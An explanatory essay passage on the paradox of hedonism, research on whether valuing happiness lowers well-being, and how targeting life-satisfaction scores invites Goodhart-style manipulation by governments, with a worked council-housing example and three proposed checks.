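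*Asking* is the easiest method when the doubt is about someone else's goals, and she can use it on herself too. General questions about what she wants from life will probably get general answers, so it would be better to describe an ordinary week in each job, including the mood and sense of progress it would bring, and ask which she would take. She could answer again a month later, with the jobs in a different order and without looking at her first answer. If her answers match, she can be more confident that her preference is settled. A desire theorist would count this as evidence of what is good for her, while a hedonist would say she has learned only what she wants.

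Her answers might also change each time. If so, she may have no settled goal to discover, and she would not gain the 0.2 points a year from learning it. More experiments and waiting would then only postpone the choice. She could take C, which does fairly well by both standards, or decide which standard to live by.

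## How maximising a chosen target goes wrong

Aiming at happiness can leave a person with less of it. John Stuart Mill came to this view after a depression at the age of 20, when he realised that achieving all his aims as a reformer would not make him happy. He wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873) that happy people "have their minds fixed on some object other than their own happiness", such as an art they pursue for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian philosopher, called this the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

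Sidgwick's explanation is that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than the pleasure itself. A chess player enjoys a close game because she wants to win it. If she plays only for the enjoyment, she cares less about winning and so enjoys the game less. Sidgwick thought this hardly applied to passive pleasures of the senses, such as a warm bath.

The paradox doesn't refute hedonism, because happiness could be the only thing good in itself even if people get more of it by aiming at other things. Sidgwick thought a hedonist who understood the danger of aiming directly at happiness could avoid it by choosing pursuits that would make her happy and then becoming absorbed in them.

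### Trying to be happy, and checking

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, tested how trying to be happy and monitoring one's happiness affect mood. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, whose discords make it hard to tell whether one is enjoying it. Some people just listened, while others tried to feel as happy as possible, moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, or did both. People who used the slider ended up less happy, both by their own rating and on a drawing of a face they could adjust from a frown to a smile. Trying to be happy also lowered mood, but mainly by people's own rating.

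Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary. They point out that the slider may have led people to report their happiness more accurately without making them less happy. The people who just listened may have said they felt better because they assumed that music cheers people up.

The researchers also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later asked how the evening had gone. About 83 per cent enjoyed it less than they had expected. On a 10-point scale, the shortfall averaged 2.43 points for people who had planned a big party, 1.57 for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

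But people can be disappointed and still have a good time. Each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, holding planned time and spending constant. If that figure is in scale points, people who expected more enjoyed themselves slightly more, by 0.18 points (1 − 0.82) for each extra point they expected. The finding about preparation is better evidence for the paradox. People who planned to spend longer preparing enjoyed the evening less than others with the same expectations, though some of them may have been hosts who spent the evening working.

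### An experiment on valuing happiness

In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues tried to make people value happiness more without telling them to feel happy. They told 70 young women that the study was about television. Some read a made-up newspaper article saying that unusually happy people are more successful, healthy and popular. The rest read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a happy couple's evening out followed by the wife's sudden death.

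Among the 35 women who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a worse balance of positive to negative feelings. They were also more disappointed with how they felt, at 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 1.71 for the others. The article made no clear difference to the women who saw the sad film. This fits the researchers' explanation, since people don't expect to feel happy while watching a death and so aren't disappointed when they don't.

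If the article had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. The experiment had 35 people, so this is modest evidence, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. The article may also have made readers compare themselves with unusually happy people. The researchers found no such effect on mood when women watched a neutral film, but the comparison might lower their mood only when something should be making them happy.

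In the same paper, Mauss and colleagues surveyed 59 women in Denver. Those who valued happiness more were less satisfied with their lives and had a worse balance of good and bad feelings, but only if they had been under little stress. One of the seven statements used to measure how much they valued happiness was "I would like to be happier than I generally am". Unhappy people are more likely to agree with this statement, however much they value happiness.

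### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) dropped that statement, added two new ones and split the scale into two parts. One measures aspiring to happiness, with statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". The other measures concern about happiness, with statements such as "If I don't feel happy, I worry about it".

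They gave the new scale to 772 people in three samples. Concern had a correlation of −0.44 with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological well-being and freedom from depression. In the two samples they followed up six months later, it was −0.45. The correlations for aspiring were close to zero, at −0.05 and −0.10. Among people who were equally concerned, those who aspired more to happiness had higher well-being.

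In one of these samples, 159 women also kept a diary for eight days, recording the best event of each day and how they felt about their feelings. Women who were more concerned about happiness were more often disappointed in their feelings during good events, and women who felt this disappointment had lower well-being six months later. Zerwas and colleagues did not test whether concern predicted a change in well-being, so unhappiness may have caused the concern. People who agree with "I get somewhat distressed if I don't feel happy" are also partly reporting distress. Still, 16 of the 20 associations between concern and well-being remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to worry.

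### How strong the effect looks now

Surveys with the original scale have given mixed results. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, found that valuing happiness went with slightly lower life satisfaction among 683 people in Belgium (−0.15). He also describes an international study in which valuing happiness correlated with well-being at −0.26 in the United States, 0.31 in Russia and 0.25 in East Asia, with no clear relationship in Germany. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* mentions other positive results from Chinese people and Filipino adolescents. One proposed explanation is that people in these places look for happiness in their relationships with others. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* found that Spanish women who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but it found no clear overall relationship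 between valuing happiness and the study's other two measures of well-being.

A much larger study by Kuan-Ju Huang, *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. Those who valued happiness more were generally *more* satisfied with their lives, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings. When people came to value happiness more, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, but their positive and negative feelings had both increased. Fixed differences between people can't explain this second result, because it comes from following the same people over time, but other changes in their lives might.

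There is now little reason to think that wanting to be happy generally makes people unhappy. Worrying about whether one is happy enough is associated with lower well-being, at least in North American samples, but it is unclear how much of this difference the worry itself causes. Fleurbaey and Schwandt's non-maximisers had higher well-being, but that may be because people whose lives are going well find it easier to put other goals first.

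### Aiming at happiness without watching it

Hansenne also measured how far people plan their days around activities they expect to enjoy. When he analysed this together with how much people value happiness, such planning was associated with higher life satisfaction (0.39) and valuing happiness with lower satisfaction (−0.30). People with enjoyable options may find it easier to plan this way, so the planning may not be what makes them satisfied. Still, it resembles Sidgwick's advice to think about happiness when choosing an activity and then pay attention to the activity.

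Too much analysis can also lead to a worse choice. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked an art poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each poster were less satisfied with their choice two weeks later, and less likely to have hung the poster up. In another study, people who had analysed their reasons for how they felt about a relationship predicted its future less accurately, unless they then had to give a rating within three seconds. Someone comparing two activities could therefore write down a quick rating of each before listing reasons.

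She should also limit how often she checks. Suppose tracking her feelings lowers her happiness by 0.3 points on each day she does it, and what she learns lets her make a change that raises it by 0.1 points a day. Over a year, the change would add about 37 points. Tracking every day would subtract about 110 points, but tracking for one week every three months would subtract only about 8.

*Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* found that, among 7,443 people in 40 countries, those who felt more pressure from society to be happy and not sad tended to have lower well-being, especially in countries with high happiness rankings. The study can't show that the pressure harms people, because unhappy people may notice it more. But a government that wants happier citizens has some reason not to keep telling them to be happy.

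### When a survey score becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a ministry tests 100 programmes whose true effects on life satisfaction average 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Survey error adds noise with the same standard deviation, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of

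√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

If the true effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 results will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.28 = 1.0 points. But half the variance is error, so the winner's true effect will average only about 0.65 points, because it won partly through an error in its favour. The ministry should test the winning programme again on new people before expanding it, and use the second result.

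The score becomes even less reliable when people's jobs depend on it. The manager of a job centre could survey clients just after a friendly phone call, or stop contacting those who are doing badly. A statistics office could raise the score by changing the order of its questions. Angus Deaton found that Americans placed their lives lower on the ladder if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, and that this effect was larger than that of the worst of the 2008 financial crisis.

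Such changes could look very valuable. If a new question order raised the average score of 50 million adults by 0.1 points for a year without improving anyone's life, it would appear to produce 5 million WELLBYs. At the UK Treasury's central value of £13,000 each, those would be worth £65 billion.

### Whether governments would manipulate the reports

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2009) that governments should not try to maximise reported happiness. They say that once the figure matters politically, governments have a reason to influence it, as they do with other statistics. For example, a government can lower the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Citizens who want more help or dislike the government also have a reason to report less happiness than they feel.

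Frey and Stutzer also object that maximising a score leaves citizens with nothing to do but report their feelings, when they may care about having a say in decisions. They want researchers to publish their findings for voters and politicians to debate. They think happiness research can also help people choose better political institutions.

Supporters of well-being as a goal can reply that their opponents' argument applies to every important statistic. Governments have tampered with deficit and unemployment figures, and the usual response is to have an independent office produce them rather than stop measuring. Strategic answers should also matter little in a large national survey, where one person has almost no influence on the average. And a ministry can use life satisfaction to compare programmes in trials without making the national average a test of its own success.

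In HuffPost, Fleurbaey argues that policies to raise well-being probably serve even the non-maximisers, but this doesn't answer the worry about manipulation. An independent office is a better but partial answer, because it can stop a minister from rewriting the questions but not from trying to persuade people to expect less.

### Better lives and lower standards

Suppose a tenant's life satisfaction depends on her conditions, c, and the standard, s, by which she judges them:

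score = 5 + c − s.

A tenant lives in a damp flat, with c = 4 and s = 6, so her score is 3. If the council repairs the flat and c rises to 5, her score rises to 4. If it instead sends her leaflets saying damp is normal and s falls to 5, her score also rises to 4. For 1,000 such tenants, either policy produces 1,000 WELLBYs in a year. If the repairs cost £4 million and the leaflets £50,000, the leaflets look 80 times as cost-effective. The leaflets may also make the damp last longer, because satisfied tenants complain less.

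A council can't solve this by ignoring every gain that comes from a change of standards, because some of these changes are good for people, as with the singer who came to love teaching. In such cases the person usually feels better too, and would approve of the change if she knew how it had come about. But the tenants' new standards mainly save the council money, and few tenants would approve of the change if they knew why the council had sent the leaflets.

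Researchers can find out which kind of change has occurred by having people rate a fixed description of someone's life before and after a programme. Suppose tenants read about a woman in a damp flat and rate her life 3, then rate it 4 after receiving the leaflets. They have changed their standards or their use of the scale, which could explain the whole rise in their own scores. If the council had repaired their flats instead, we would expect their own scores to rise while their rating of the woman stayed about the same. The test will miss people who lower their standards only for themselves, which adaptive preferences may lead them to do.

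### Three checks

Suppose the council can afford one of three options, and pilot studies give these invented results for a year.

| Option | Gain in life satisfaction | Gain in happiness | Change in days ill per tenant | Tenants who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the flats | 0.5 | 0.3 | −3 | 70% |
| Persuade tenants that damp is normal | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 | 5% |
| Close a clinic and use the money to cut rents | 0.7 | 0.1 | +4 | 25% |

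If the council maximises life satisfaction alone, it will close the clinic. It could prevent this with *a limit on losses in other goods*, such as ruling out any option that adds more than one day of illness per tenant. It should set the limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that its favourite option meets. A strict limit can block a large benefit because of a small loss, so the council should leave room for ordinary trade-offs.

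The campaign now has the highest score, but a second measure that nobody is trying to maximise gives the council a reason to doubt that score. If tenants are more satisfied but feel no better from day to day, their standards may have fallen. The council should investigate before spending the money. It should also keep the second measure out of performance targets and bonuses, or managers will start trying to raise it too.

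The third check is to *ask those affected*, after explaining what each option involves and how it would raise their scores. Most tenants prefer the repairs. The council should ask before the programme starts, because a successful campaign would change the standards people use to answer. It should also show tenants what a dry flat is like, in case they have stopped hoping for one.

The woman with the two job offers can use the same checks. If she takes the $140,000 job to raise her life satisfaction, she can also record how she sleeps, set a minimum in advance for how often she sees her friends, and ask them after six months how she seems. The council should also ask the clinic's other patients, since the table covers only tenants.
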